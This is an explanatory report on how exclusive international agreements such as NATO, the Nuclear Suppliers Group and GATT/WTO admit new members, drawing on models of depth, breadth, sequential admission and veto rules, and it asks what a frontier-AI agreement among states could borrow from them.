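# How Exclusive International Agreements Admit New Members, and What a Frontier-AI Agreement Could Use

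## What exclusive agreements are and how a state joins one

An exclusive agreement, or club, is an international agreement whose existing members can refuse a state that wants to join. An applicant may wait for years or never be admitted. Some other agreements are open to every state that wants to take part. Many clubs begin with a few states and grow, and their admission rules affect both who joins and how the agreement develops.

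Any state can join the Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Criminal Court, which gives legal protection to the court and the people who work for it. Its Article 34, reproduced in CJAD's *Signature/ratification/acceptance/approval/accession* (a page in a legal database at the University of Nottingham), opened the agreement for signature by all states from September 2002 to June 2004 and lets any state join later. To join, a government sends a document to the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and it doesn't need any other government's approval. NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, admits new members only by invitation. Under Article 10 of its founding treaty, the members must agree unanimously to invite a state, so any one of them can block a candidate. The candidate must be a European state that can further the treaty's principles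 and contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. Once invited, it joins by a similar final step, depositing a document with the government of the United States.

### The terms

Accession is the legal act by which a state joins a treaty that other states negotiated. It has the same legal effect as ratification, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties. States that took part in the negotiations usually sign first and ratify afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that a signature subject to ratification does not bind a state to the treaty until the state ratifies it, though in the meantime the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that comes later can join in one step by acceding, if the treaty allows it. A treaty may allow accession by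 all other states or by a limited number. If it has no provision on accession, a newcomer needs the agreement of the states that negotiated it.

Some exclusive groups have no treaty for a state to join. One is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024) describes it as a voluntary arrangement, and a state joins when all the participants agree.

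Suppose five families on a street agree to mind one another's children and write a rota. These families are the founders, and a family that moves in a year later and accepts the rota as it stands is a latecomer. The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Its latecomers include China, which joined in 2004, and Mexico, which joined in 2012, according to the group's list of participants.

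Depth is how far an agreement makes its members change what they would otherwise do. An agreement that asks only for what its members would have done anyway has no depth, even if they all comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) proposed this measure in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* because they distrusted the high compliance rates that other scholars were reporting. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three quarters. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about as few wrong notes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply with their treaties because they sign treaties that ask little of them.

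Deeper agreements are also harder to enforce. In a simple model of two states that each start with a 100 percent tariff, Downs and colleagues worked out how long a state that cheats must be shut out of cooperation to remove the gain from cheating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but in general, the more an agreement requires of its members, the more each can gain by breaking it while the others comply.

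Breadth is how many states, or how much of the regulated activity, an agreement covers. These can differ a lot when a few states account for most of the activity, and then which states join matters far more than how many. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against gases that destroy the ozone layer, entered into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but these members accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the gases (Gilligan 2004, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*).

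A club benefit is something members receive and can deny to outsiders. The families on the rota can refuse to mind a non-member's child, but if they cleared snow from the street, everybody who lived there would gain. Gilligan's test is whether a state can aim its policy at particular countries. A state can set a lower tariff for a partner's goods than for everybody else's, but it cannot emit one quantity of an ozone-destroying gas toward its partners and another toward outsiders. A benefit that members can withhold gives outsiders a reason to meet the terms of admission, and Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, count this among the main reasons states restrict membership.

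Members can also extend a club benefit to a non-member. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from guidelines that had barred most nuclear trade with the country. India has since concluded cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier states. Hibbs judges that full membership would now do little to improve India's access to reactors and fuel. Membership would still give India status and a part in writing the rules.

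### What a joining rule settles

Every rule of admission, however short, has to settle four things:

1. Who may apply?
2. What must an applicant do before it enters?
3. Who decides?
4. What rights and duties does the entrant get, and when?

An agreement can be lenient on one of these and strict on another, so calling it open or closed tells us little. In the world trade system, any government that controls its own trade policy is eligible, but Koremenos and colleagues note that the World Trade Organization requires candidates to bring key domestic economic rules into line with its own. Politics also affects how fast a candidate gets through. Davis (2025) recounts in *Who Joins the Club?* that Japan and South Korea had help as Cold War allies, while China entered only in 2001.

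Conditions set before entry can make a candidate change its laws or build up its forces, as NATO asks of candidates. They can also help members sort candidates. A state that intends to break the rules will be less willing to accept demanding conditions in order to join, so members can learn something about a candidate's intentions from its willingness to meet them. Koremenos and colleagues add that members learn nothing from a state's decision to join when the conditions are too easy to meet. They offer this as a conjecture, and it assumes that members hold every candidate to roughly the same conditions, which they often do not. Davis analysed more than 200 multilateral economic organisations and found that a state was significantly more likely to be a member if it was allied with the other members or voted like them at the United Nations. She reports that few organisations have a standard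 review of whether a candidate complies with their rules, and that allies get in faster and on easier terms. Admission may therefore show that a state has reformed, or only that it has good relations with existing members.

Under some agreements, such as the criminal court's, the applicant alone decides whether it joins. Under others, every existing member must agree. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, decides by consensus. India applied in 2016 and had still not been admitted in January 2026, despite support from a majority of members, including the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre.

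The fourth item is easy to overlook, but membership can come in parts. A newcomer may get extra time to meet some obligations, as the World Trade Organization sometimes allows, or a seat without a vote. The vote can matter more than any other part of membership. India and Pakistan both applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and because the group decides by consensus, whichever entered first could then block the other for good. The participants could admit one of them on condition that it not vote against the other's application. Hibbs observes that this would compromise the consensus rule on a very important decision.

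### The problem of widening

A small group of like-minded states can agree on demanding rules, but it leaves out states whose conduct affects whether the rules work and whose consent would give the rules legitimacy. Yet admitting those states may weaken the rules.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has faced this problem since it was founded. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada and heavy water supplied by the United States, both for peaceful purposes. Seven states formed the group the next year to prevent this from happening again. India and Pakistan remained outside the group and kept developing their nuclear technology, partly through trade that violated its guidelines, and both tested weapons in 1998. In 2004 Pakistan confirmed that its leading procurement agent had passed uranium-enrichment know-how to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The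 group's legitimacy also suffered, as India long regarded it as an unjust cartel of rich states. The group has since grown from seven participants to 48. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American foreign-policy research institute, it expanded to get every supplier state to follow the guidelines and to reinforce good conduct, including that of the new participants.

By that reasoning, India and Pakistan are the states the group should most want as members, and Hibbs grants that their entry would in principle help the wider effort against the spread of nuclear weapons. But he also warns that if either state joined and then acted against the guidelines, it could damage the system from within. Pakistan has no significant record of administering nuclear trade controls. India has joined three other export-control groups since 2016, and an official of one supplier government told Hibbs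 that India "has been difficult" in them. That single anonymous remark, made without details, is weak evidence, though it does show what members worry about.

Admitting new members can weaken an agreement in several ways, which call for different remedies. One is that reluctant states may insist on softer rules before they join. How serious this is depends on whether all members must follow the same rule. Gilligan shows in a formal model that the conflict between having more members and demanding more of them disappears once members can set their policies at different levels. The Montreal Protocol allows this, so an additional member need not weaken the others' commitments. Limited evidence supports him. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, reports that the few tests that compare agreements at their founding find little sign that those with more members demand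 less.

A newcomer can do harm in other ways, however. Under a consensus rule, it can block every later attempt to tighten the agreement, even if it accepted the original terms. It can also cheat, which disrupts cooperation among the other members. Koremenos and colleagues cite an argument about three states that punish violations by suspending cooperation. Each time the third state breaks the treaty, the other two have to stop cooperating with each other to punish it, so they may be better off without it. Founders can also keep some control by choosing the order and speed in which they admit candidates. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* examines this choice.

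### Why the problem arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in a few states, above all the United States and China, develop these systems, so a small group of governments could in principle bring most of the activity under common rules. But the risks cross borders. A model trained in one country can help a person in a second attack computer networks in a third, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it anywhere with suitable machines. States that build no frontier systems therefore have a stake in the rules, and some have reason to object if others write the rules without them.

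Any such rules would probably refer to compute, the specialised chips and computing work that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training work is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full speed, though real chips fall short of their top speed. Governments find the unit attractive because they can write a threshold into an agreement as a number, and a developer needs a great many chips and a great deal of electricity to cross it. It is harder to establish from outside whether a developer has crossed the threshold, since a data centre that is training a new model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions. An agreement therefore needs verification, the means by which members check that other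 members keep the rules. These may include reports, inspections, and records of who holds which chips. Without them, a government has to take the others' word for it, and Koremenos and colleagues point out that cooperation becomes much harder to sustain when states cannot tell what their partners are doing.

A state outside the agreement can undermine it even if it has no leading AI company. It can host data centres for developers who want to avoid the members' limits, if they can get chips there. It can also help build a rival body. China did something comparable in development finance when it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which the United States and Japan declined to join. Davis sees the bank as a strategy of building parallel institutions. Members of an AI agreement could offer chips or technical help to states that join and withhold both from those that refuse. But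 outsiders would still benefit from the safety that the members' restraint produces, so a state that values this safety but dislikes the limits may prefer to stay out. The founders would then have to decide how much to concede to bring it in.

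## Why founders start small and admit members in sequence

Founders can avoid some of these concessions by settling the rules among themselves and admitting reluctant states later. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began this way. Six states signed its founding treaty, the Treaty of Rome, while some other West European governments did not want such close economic integration. Gilligan notes that the treaty would presumably have required less integration if those governments had taken part.

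In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom offered a general argument for why rational founders would begin with far fewer members than they eventually hope to have. Other scholars at the time were mostly asking why states want multilateral agreements.

### The argument

The states around a polluted sea differ in how much pollution they will tolerate. Suppose every member of a treaty must keep to the same limit, which the members set by vote. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed a two-thirds majority when they made this argument, but Gilligan restates it with eleven states and a simple majority. If all eleven join, they adopt the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers, because that state is in the middle and no other limit can win a majority against its choice. If only the five strictest states join, they adopt the third-strictest state's choice, which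 is a much tighter limit.

Founders who start small can add members later and still limit the loss of depth if any change needs two-thirds of the votes. That rule makes the existing level of cooperation hard to lower as well as hard to raise. The founders choose a deep level while they are alone, and each newcomer then has only one vote against it. They can also make the least willing candidates wait until their preferences have moved closer to the existing level. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) describes this as using sequential voting to limit how far new members dilute the agreement. A large agreement that began small should therefore be deeper than one that began large.

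### An illustration with five states

In this invented example, five states prefer depths of 10, 9, 8, 4 and 2, where 0 means no agreement. A state's loss is the distance between the actual depth and the depth it prefers. Depth starts at 0 and moves in small steps, each of which needs the votes of four-fifths of the members. The small steps matter because the state that prefers 4 would accept a single jump from 0 to 7, since 7 is closer to 4 than 0 is.

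If all five states are founding members, a change needs four votes. All five vote to raise the depth to 2, and four vote to raise it further to 4. Only three want to go beyond 4, so the depth stops there.

Suppose instead that only the first three states found the agreement. Four-fifths of three is 2.4, so all three must agree, and they raise the depth to 8, the level the third state prefers. The states that prefer 4 and 2 then join. Both would like to lower the depth, but they have only two of the four votes they need, so it stays at 8.

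The same five states reach different depths under other voting rules:

| Votes needed for a change | All five found it | Three found it | After the other two join |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Four-fifths | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| All members | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Under a simple majority, starting small brings no lasting gain. The three founders agree on a depth of 9, but once both newcomers join, the newcomers and the founder that prefers 8 hold three of the five votes and lower the depth again. Under unanimity, the founders gain most from starting small, because the least willing state would otherwise have held everyone to 2.

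The newcomers must still want to join. The state that prefers a depth of 2 loses 2 if it stays outside and 6 if it enters at a depth of 8, so it joins only if the club benefit is worth at least 4. The state that prefers 4 loses 4 either way, so any benefit will bring it in. If all five had founded the agreement at a depth of 4, the state that prefers 2 would have lost 2 inside or outside and would have needed almost no benefit to join. By going deep first, the founders increase the benefit needed to bring in the last state.

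If the founders cannot do what it takes to bring in the two reluctant states, they may be left with three members at a depth of 8 when they could have had five at 4. Suppose total effort is depth times the number of members. If all the states are the same size, the small agreement produces 24 units and the large one 20. But if each reluctant state is twice the size of a founder, and so counts as two members, the large agreement produces 28. Gilligan argues more generally that excluding states gets more from the keen ones but gives up whatever the others would have done.

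The founders may also regret admitting the others too early. Suppose the third founder changes its mind and now prefers 9. The three founders alone would raise the depth to 9, but in an agreement of five they need a fourth vote, and neither newcomer will give it. Founders who expect to want more depth later therefore have a reason to finish deepening the agreement before they admit more members. European governments have argued about this. According to Stone and colleagues, Britain traditionally preferred a wider union and the looser coordination that would follow, while France and Germany were wary of admitting more states before they had completed monetary union.

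### The evidence for sequence

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom took their evidence from the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Stone and colleagues read that evidence as suggesting that admitting members in sequence explains the deep integration of the Union and of some of the environmental bodies. The Union seems to fit this explanation well, since its cooperation deepened as it grew from six members.

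But the Union is a single case, and other explanations fit it too. Gilligan cites a model by Pahre in which each new member adds to what the group can contribute to a shared good, so growth deepens cooperation whatever the order of entry. Twenty environmental agreements are also a small sample, and their founders chose how many states to start with. Founders who badly wanted deep cooperation may have kept the group small and then deepened the agreement for the same reason. The sequence would then explain little, even if agreements that began small did turn out deeper. A convincing test would compare founders with similar aims, some of whom started small and some of whom admitted everybody at the start.

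### Whether members must all do the same

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed that all members are held to the same policy level, but Gilligan objects that many agreements have no such requirement. He imagines three states that share a body of water, two of them committed to cleaning it up and the third not. The third state wants to keep its own pollution high but gains nothing when the others pollute, so adding it gives them no reason to pollute more. A treaty that sets strict limits for the first two and a looser limit for the third, still below its present pollution, leaves all three better off.

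In his formal model, each state has an ideal level for its own pollution and wants every other state's to be zero. Its loss is the square of the gap between its own pollution and its ideal, plus the square of each other state's pollution. A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty, with a separate limit for each state it invites. If any invited state refuses, the proposer is again chosen at random. Once all accept, if a state cheats, every member goes back to its old pollution level for a period. The proposer therefore offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply.

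Gilligan works this out for five states, four whose ideal pollution level is 1 and a fifth whose ideal is 2. In a treaty among all five, the proposer pollutes 0.514, the next three states 0.11 each, and the fifth 1.34. If the first four could commit to excluding the fifth, the proposer would pollute 0.465 and the other three 0.333 each, while the fifth stayed at 2. Total pollution is 2.182 with all five in the treaty and 3.465 with four. The fifth state's cut is worth so much to the others that three of them accept much stricter limits in return, while the proposer cuts slightly less than it would in the smaller treaty.

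Gilligan acknowledges a large weakness in the model. The fifth state would lose less outside the agreement (0.549) than inside it (0.739). It signs only because nothing takes effect until every invited state accepts, so refusing would only prolong the negotiations. Real treaties usually enter into force once a substantial number of states have ratified, so a reluctant state can wait for the others to go ahead without it. The model also covers only a single bargain and its enforcement, with no later votes in which newcomers could block a change, so it doesn't address that part of the argument for admitting members in sequence.

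The history of some agreements does support Gilligan. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was the 1947 treaty that governed world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Its founders invited a wide range of states, and he finds no case in which they kept a state out for being too protectionist. India, one of the most protectionist states, joined in 1948.

In the European Union, by contrast, members share a single policy in some fields. When the Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on goods including frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. For the currency union, which has one money supply for all its members, governments set strict entry conditions on budget deficits and inflation, and discussed letting a core group go ahead while others waited. In some other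 fields, members have moved from uniform rules to recognising one another's rules, which Gilligan suggests may be a way around the trade-off. Founders therefore have a stronger case for starting small when all members must share one policy than when some can be given lighter duties or more time.

### How the size of the leading state matters

The models so far leave out power. Stone and colleagues add a leading state, the largest, that decides how much effort to demand and from which states. Every state in the coalition makes the same effort, but a large state's effort produces more. All states benefit, including those that contribute nothing. If a member shirks, the leader threatens to stop the whole enterprise for a time.

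A small state's own contribution barely changes what it receives, so as the leader asks for more, small states are the first to do better by shirking. The leader must therefore choose between a demanding agreement among large states and a less demanding one with more members. A very large leader would also lose more by stopping cooperation altogether than by tolerating one small shirker, so small states have little reason to believe its threat to stop.

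To see how these pressures combine, Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of imaginary systems of states, each with a leader between a third and a half as large as all the other states together. In systems with many small states, the effort demanded rose from 1.80 with the smallest leader to 2.86 with the largest, while the coalition's share of the other states' combined size fell from 44 to 32 percent. In the model, larger leaders therefore tend to build narrower, deeper agreements than smaller leaders do. Stone and colleagues say they cannot yet verify the prediction about depth.

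Even within the model, a coalition can widen without losing depth. In one hypothetical example, the leader had to ask for less with each enlargement. In another, with the same total size but no very small states, the leader could ask for more each time, from 10.45 with only the two largest states to 14.88 with all five. The trade-off comes from states whose contributions are too small to matter much even to themselves.

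Stone and colleagues are closer to Gilligan on the logic than they appear. They grant in a footnote that a leader who could set a separate quota for each state would do better, and that the best such arrangement would include every state. They set this possibility aside because they think real agreements rarely work that way. The United Nations, for example, sets contributions by a formula that roughly follows economic size, and trade negotiators usually cut tariffs by a common proportion. Gilligan's counterexample is the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that gave each member its own limit on greenhouse gases. Stone and colleagues reply that the negotiators there mostly argued about general rules and exceptions to them, and that the bargaining was inefficient. The remaining disagreement is about how closely negotiators can fit obligations to each country before the bargaining becomes too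 inefficient.

They also consider what happens when members can shut out states that contribute nothing, but lose something themselves by doing so. In that version every state contributes, because a state that refuses gets nothing, and the leader no longer has to moderate its demands to keep small states in. The larger the leader, the more willing it is to accept the loss from excluding others. This is the strongest result in favour of club benefits, though it assumes that members can withhold the whole benefit. Where they cannot, an institution that detects shirking sooner also makes the agreement deeper and broader in the model, because a shirker enjoys its gain for less time.

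### The trade agreements as they grew

The best statistical evidence on membership growth comes from *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, which follows GATT and the World Trade Organization as they added members. It uses a gravity model, a standard method that predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. If two members trade more than the model would predict without the agreement, the excess is an estimate of the agreement's depth in practice. A 2021 draft tested whether this excess shrank as more states joined, using about 681,000 yearly trade flows between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012.

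In the main estimates, the effect on trade between members faded as membership grew. With ten members, GATT raised that trade by roughly 20 percent. By the mid-1960s, when it had about 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The World Trade Organization started in 1995 with 98 members, by the study's count, and an effect of nearly 50 percent. That effect was also no longer statistically significant by around 2005, when the organization had about 148 members.

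The results for GATT are less secure than those for the World Trade Organization. When the researchers used another estimation method, which keeps pairs of countries that trade little or nothing, GATT had no significant effect at any membership size, so there was no decline to find. The World Trade Organization's effect still faded, at between 125 and 135 members. With a different dataset and looser controls, GATT's effect shrank as membership grew but never disappeared.

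The effect of size is harder to separate from other changes over time. Membership rose in most years, so anything else that steadily reduced the value of membership would look like an effect of size. The economist Andrew Rose had reported in 2004 that the effect of the trade system declined from one negotiating round to the next, but he offered no reason. The study's controls remove changes that affected a country's dealings with all its partners in a given year, but not changes in the value of shared membership.

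The proposed cause is consensus decision-making, which gave every new member a veto. Members had agreed to limit tariffs, but they could still protect their industries in other ways, such as through product rules or an undervalued currency, and each additional member made it harder to agree on forbidding these. Enforcement also suffered, because under GATT a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Only about two-fifths of rulings in favour of a complaint led to full compliance.

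This need not contradict Gilligan, who uses GATT as an example of an agreement without a trade-off. He was describing how states set up an agreement, while the study describes what happened to one over decades. Bearce and Eldredge, who co-wrote the study, had found with another colleague in 2015 that agreements with more founding members tended to have deeper written commitments. A founding bargain can give each state its own tariff levels, but once states are inside, they all have the same right to block, however different their obligations.

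The results also show a limit to what founders gain by starting small. In the five-state illustration, newcomers cannot lower the depth from 8. Similarly, new members of GATT did not undo its tariff cuts, and its written obligations grew from round to round. But a rule that nobody can relax may still lose its effect when members find ways around it, and the founders then need the newcomers' votes to repair it. Replacing GATT with the World Trade Organization took more than eight years of negotiation and heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community. In the main estimates, the WTO had a larger effect with 98 members than GATT had with ten.

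## Who decides on entry, and by what criteria

Founders can admit states in sequence only if their agreement lets them make a state wait, and some agreements do not. Entry rules fall into three broad types, which differ in what an applicant can know before applying and in who can block its entry.

| Entry rule | Example | What the applicant can predict | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to any state that accepts the text | The agreement on the International Criminal Court's privileges and immunities | Its duties and its date of entry | Nobody, once it counts as a state |
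| Open to any state that meets published criteria | GATT's route for former colonies | What it needs to qualify, and that qualifying is enough | Whoever judges whether it meets the criteria |
| At the members' discretion | The Nuclear Suppliers Group | Very little about the price or the date | Any member, or enough of them to defeat a vote |

### Open entry and published criteria

Under an open rule, a state may join without intending to keep its obligations, or without the officials and money to keep them. Even an open rule can exclude some applicants. Development and Cooperation's *What geopolitics have to do with golf clubs*, a review of a book by Davis, notes that organisations open to all states leave the word "state" undefined. Taiwan, for example, has an efficient government but remains outside the United Nations because of its conflict with China over sovereignty.

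Published criteria exclude some states but let the others know they qualify. GATT, for example, allowed former colonies of its members to join without negotiating terms or facing a vote. Davis and Wilf, in *Joining the Club* (2017), counted 78 countries eligible for this route and 64 that used it. Any member of the World Bank's main lending arm or of the Asian Development Bank is eligible to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Gutner, in *Discriminatory Clubs*, another review of Davis's book, points out that the bank's 57 founders included Britain, France, Germany and India, none of them aligned with China on security.

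Both tests are easy to apply because they depend on facts that anyone can check. But members learn little from them about how a state will behave. A former colony, for example, could enter GATT with whatever tariffs it liked. Criteria closer to an agreement's purpose require judgement. The European Union wants candidates to have a functioning market economy, and officials can disagree about whether a country has one. Its member governments must also agree unanimously at many steps. *Unblocking decision making in EU enlargement*, a paper from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes single members obstructing candidates over bilateral disputes unrelated to the formal criteria, so a candidate can't be sure that meeting the criteria will get it in.

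### Strict and lenient regional organisations

*The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations* (Kelley, 2010) compares two models of admission. In a "convoy", every state in the region can take part without meeting set conditions. Kelley uses "club" only for organisations that enforce strict criteria, not for every agreement that can refuse an applicant.

She argues that differences among members hamper cooperation more than the number of members does. States may want different policies, lack the capacity to carry them out, or disagree about how far their neighbours may interfere in their affairs. A convoy admits states despite these differences and then tries to reduce them through persuasion, training and legal pressure, whereas a strict organisation can make a candidate change before it enters.

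Kelley's evidence favours strict entry. Some organisations that began small did well and others, such as the Andean Community, did poorly, but she finds no large one that integrated as deeply with all its members at once. African governments agreed in 1991 to aim for a single monetary zone by 2028, but groups of states advanced unevenly and some tried to proceed without the slowest. Since 1994, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has succeeded in making applicants abolish the death penalty. It has also admitted states that promised to change a disputed policy within a fixed time, usually six months. Kelley cites evidence that, on some issues at least, states admitted on a promise were less likely to make the change.

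Most of these examples are European, and Kelley stresses that European governments were unusually willing to accept limits on their sovereignty. Strict conditions also have no effect on a state that does not want to join. Her comparison does not settle whether it works better to publish demanding criteria or to judge each candidate separately, because an organisation can be strict either way.

### Discretion in the world trade system

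In the trade system, members have long judged each application separately. States that applied to GATT, apart from the former colonies, had to negotiate their terms with the members, and applicants to the World Trade Organization still do. Beyond the basic test of eligibility, the treaties set no specific conditions. A working party, which any member may join, investigates the applicant's policies and negotiates its commitments. Russia's working party had about 50 members. Admission formally requires a two-thirds majority, but members usually decide by consensus.

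Davis and Wilf describe how differently applicants were treated in this process. South Korea, an ally of the United States with high tariffs and export subsidies, applied in 1966 after receiving assurances that it would not have to liberalise much. The United States dropped its demands on cars, and South Korea joined the next year after three meetings of the working party. Poland, which the United States hoped to draw away from the Soviet Union, also joined in 1967 and kept its non-market economy. It promised to import more from members each year instead of making the usual tariff commitments. Bulgaria, which was closer to Moscow, applied in 1986 and waited until 1990 for its working party to meet. Iran applied in 1996, but the United States blocked a working party until 2005, when it and European governments offered one as an incentive in talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

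To find out whether such cases were typical, Davis and Wilf studied when 144 countries applied between 1948 and 2014. They followed each country from the year it became eligible and used a duration model to estimate how countries' characteristics affected the rate at which those that had not yet applied did so. One of their measures of political alignment compares a country's votes in the United Nations General Assembly with those of the United States, on a scale from −100 to 100. In their fullest model, each additional point raised the rate of application by about 1.3 percent.

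That effect compounds as the difference in scores grows. Bulgaria scored about −44 in the early 1980s, and Bolivia averaged about 26 from 1948 to 1987. A country with Bolivia's score would apply at about two and a half times the rate of one with Bulgaria's. The country with Bolivia's score was 23 percentage points more likely to have applied in its first year of eligibility, and the gap peaked at 32 percentage points in the thirty-ninth year. Each additional ally among the members raised the rate of application by about 6 percent. Neither a country's openness to trade nor the share of its trade with members had a consistent effect.

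Davis and Wilf also measured how long entry negotiations took for 80 countries that had to go through them. Democracies and countries that voted more like the United States finished sooner. The number of allies made no significant difference, but many allies were not in this sample because they had joined as founders or former colonies.

Davis and Wilf acknowledge that they cannot make definitive causal claims from such data. Their results also don't show how much of the selection is due to members' decisions. The former colonies did not have to negotiate, but those more aligned with members still applied sooner. Part of the pattern therefore probably comes from which states want to join, not only from how members treat them.

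Davis found that political alignment also matters in economic organisations generally, and Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The Forces of Attraction*, estimated how much. Their model attributes some membership decisions to trade ties and others to alignment. Across 231 organisations, alignment explained 44 percent of these decisions. They excluded organisations open to every state, so the figure applies only where members have some choice about whom to admit.

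Founders allow this kind of selection by writing loose entry terms. *Discriminatory Clubs* (Davis, 2023), which draws on the membership provisions of more than 300 organisations, describes entry rules as often deliberately vague and typically requiring a vote by existing members. Some regional organisations do not define their region. Other agreements add steps before the final decision. The OECD, a body of mostly rich democracies, reviews a candidate's laws and practice, and the parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must invite an outside state before it can accede.

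### Discretion or criteria

Discretion lets members consider things that are hard to write into an agreement. Members rarely expel anyone, so a bad choice may stay with them for decades, and they may want to know more about a candidate than whether its laws meet a list of requirements. They can also set special terms, as they did for Poland. An organisation that admits only states with open markets has few policies left to change. Davis and Wilf also argue that admitting protectionist states gave the trade system more chance to influence policy.

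The argument from trust is weaker than it looks, at least for trade, because members often used their discretion to reward friends and make rivals wait rather than to find the states most likely to keep the trade rules. A state's alliances may be good evidence of how it will behave in a security agreement, but they are less relevant to whether it will cut its tariffs. Carnegie's *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* examines the tension between excluding rivals for security reasons and admitting them. Davis and Wilf explain that members keep more leverage over a rival while it is outside, because they can still threaten its trade to win other concessions. Excluding the rival also means giving up some of their own trade and the chance to influence it through the organization.

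Published criteria let a government work out what it will gain from a reform and defend the reform at home on that basis. They also give a rejected state a reason it can check. This matters for fairness because, as Development and Cooperation reports, critics in poorer regions already complain that Western states do not follow the rules they promote. Criteria can also stop members from admitting weak candidates as a favour. Davis warns that admitting too many states for strategic reasons makes an organisation less effective and gives members an incentive to found new ones. But if a state the members distrust meets every condition, they must either admit it or break their own rules.

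### Why powerful members accept a veto

Unanimity is the strongest form of discretion. Powerful states often accept it even though it allows a weak member to demand concessions in return for its consent. The usual explanation is that unanimity makes an organisation more legitimate. *Accession Rules for International Institutions* (Schneider and Urpelainen, 2012) uses a formal model to show that powerful states may also gain from it, because a candidate that does not know how much reform will satisfy the most demanding member may reform more than it otherwise would.

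An invented example shows why. Suppose membership is worth 10 points to a candidate, and each unit of reform takes away 1 point. If a single gatekeeper is known to require 3 units, the candidate does 3 and comes out 7 points ahead. Now suppose every member must agree, and the strictest member is equally likely to require 3 units or 6. The candidate must choose how much to reform before it learns which. Doing 3 units gets it in half the time, for an average net gain of 2 points (half of 10, minus 3). Doing 6 always gets it in, for a net gain of 4. The candidate therefore does 6 units, twice as much as it would for the single gatekeeper.

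If membership is worth only 5, reform costing 3 leaves the candidate 0.5 worse off on average, and reform costing 6 leaves it 1 worse off, so it stays out. Under the known gatekeeper, it would have joined and gained 2. The uncertainty thus brings more reform from states that value membership highly but deters those that value it less, leaving the agreement with fewer members.

The candidate must also be uncertain enough. Suppose membership is again worth 10, and the candidate believes there is a three-in-four chance that reform costing 3 will be sufficient. That reform gives it an average gain of 4.5, more than the 4 it would get from reform costing 6. It therefore does the minimum, and a quarter of the time the strictest member turns it down.

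The example gives the candidate only one attempt. A real candidate can often start with modest reforms, see who objects and then add more, so members gain less from leaving it unsure what they will accept. Members could also publish a requirement of 6, if the candidate believed they would refuse anything less. Unanimity helps most when the candidate would not believe this, perhaps because it knows that the powerful members want it to join.

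Schneider and Urpelainen (2009), in an earlier version of the paper, described the predictions as consistent with how the World Trade Organization, the European Union and NATO grew. This is fairly weak support, since other explanations may fit the same history. Members can also undo the effect, as they did when South Korea joined GATT. They assured the country in advance that it would not have to liberalise much, which removed the uncertainty that might have made it do more.

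### What a single veto can cost

In Schneider and Urpelainen's model, the extra reforms make the organisation work better, but a member with a veto may want other concessions. Sweden and Finland applied to NATO in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and every member had to ratify their entry. Turkey strongly and publicly opposed it. According to Hanken School of Economics' *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays*, the two candidates agreed to lift arms embargoes and adopt counter-terrorism policies that Turkey demanded, and the United States authorised a sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey.

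Finland joined in April 2023. Sweden had to wait until Turkey's parliament approved its entry in January 2024 and Hungary's, the last to do so, approved it in February. Sweden joined in March, almost two years after it applied, and until then it lacked the alliance's guarantee of collective defence. The jets had nothing to do with Sweden's fitness for membership, and an existing member made that concession rather than the candidate.

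The economists Topi Miettinen and Christoph Vanberg used the Turkish case to illustrate a general model of bargaining, in a study summarised by the Hanken School of Economics. In the model, a politician publicly threatens a veto unless the others meet a demand. Backing down would then hurt the politician politically, which makes the threat more believable. Under unanimity the others must give way or wait, so every member has a reason to try the same tactic. The model predicts more delay when many parties negotiate and when they meet rarely.

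Miettinen and Vanberg conclude that requiring the votes of all members but one is enough to remove the incentive to threaten to hold out, because the others can go ahead over one member's objection. This is a theoretical result, and in practice two members with similar grievances might still hold out together. But small states that fear being outvoted would give up much less under this rule than under an ordinary majority.

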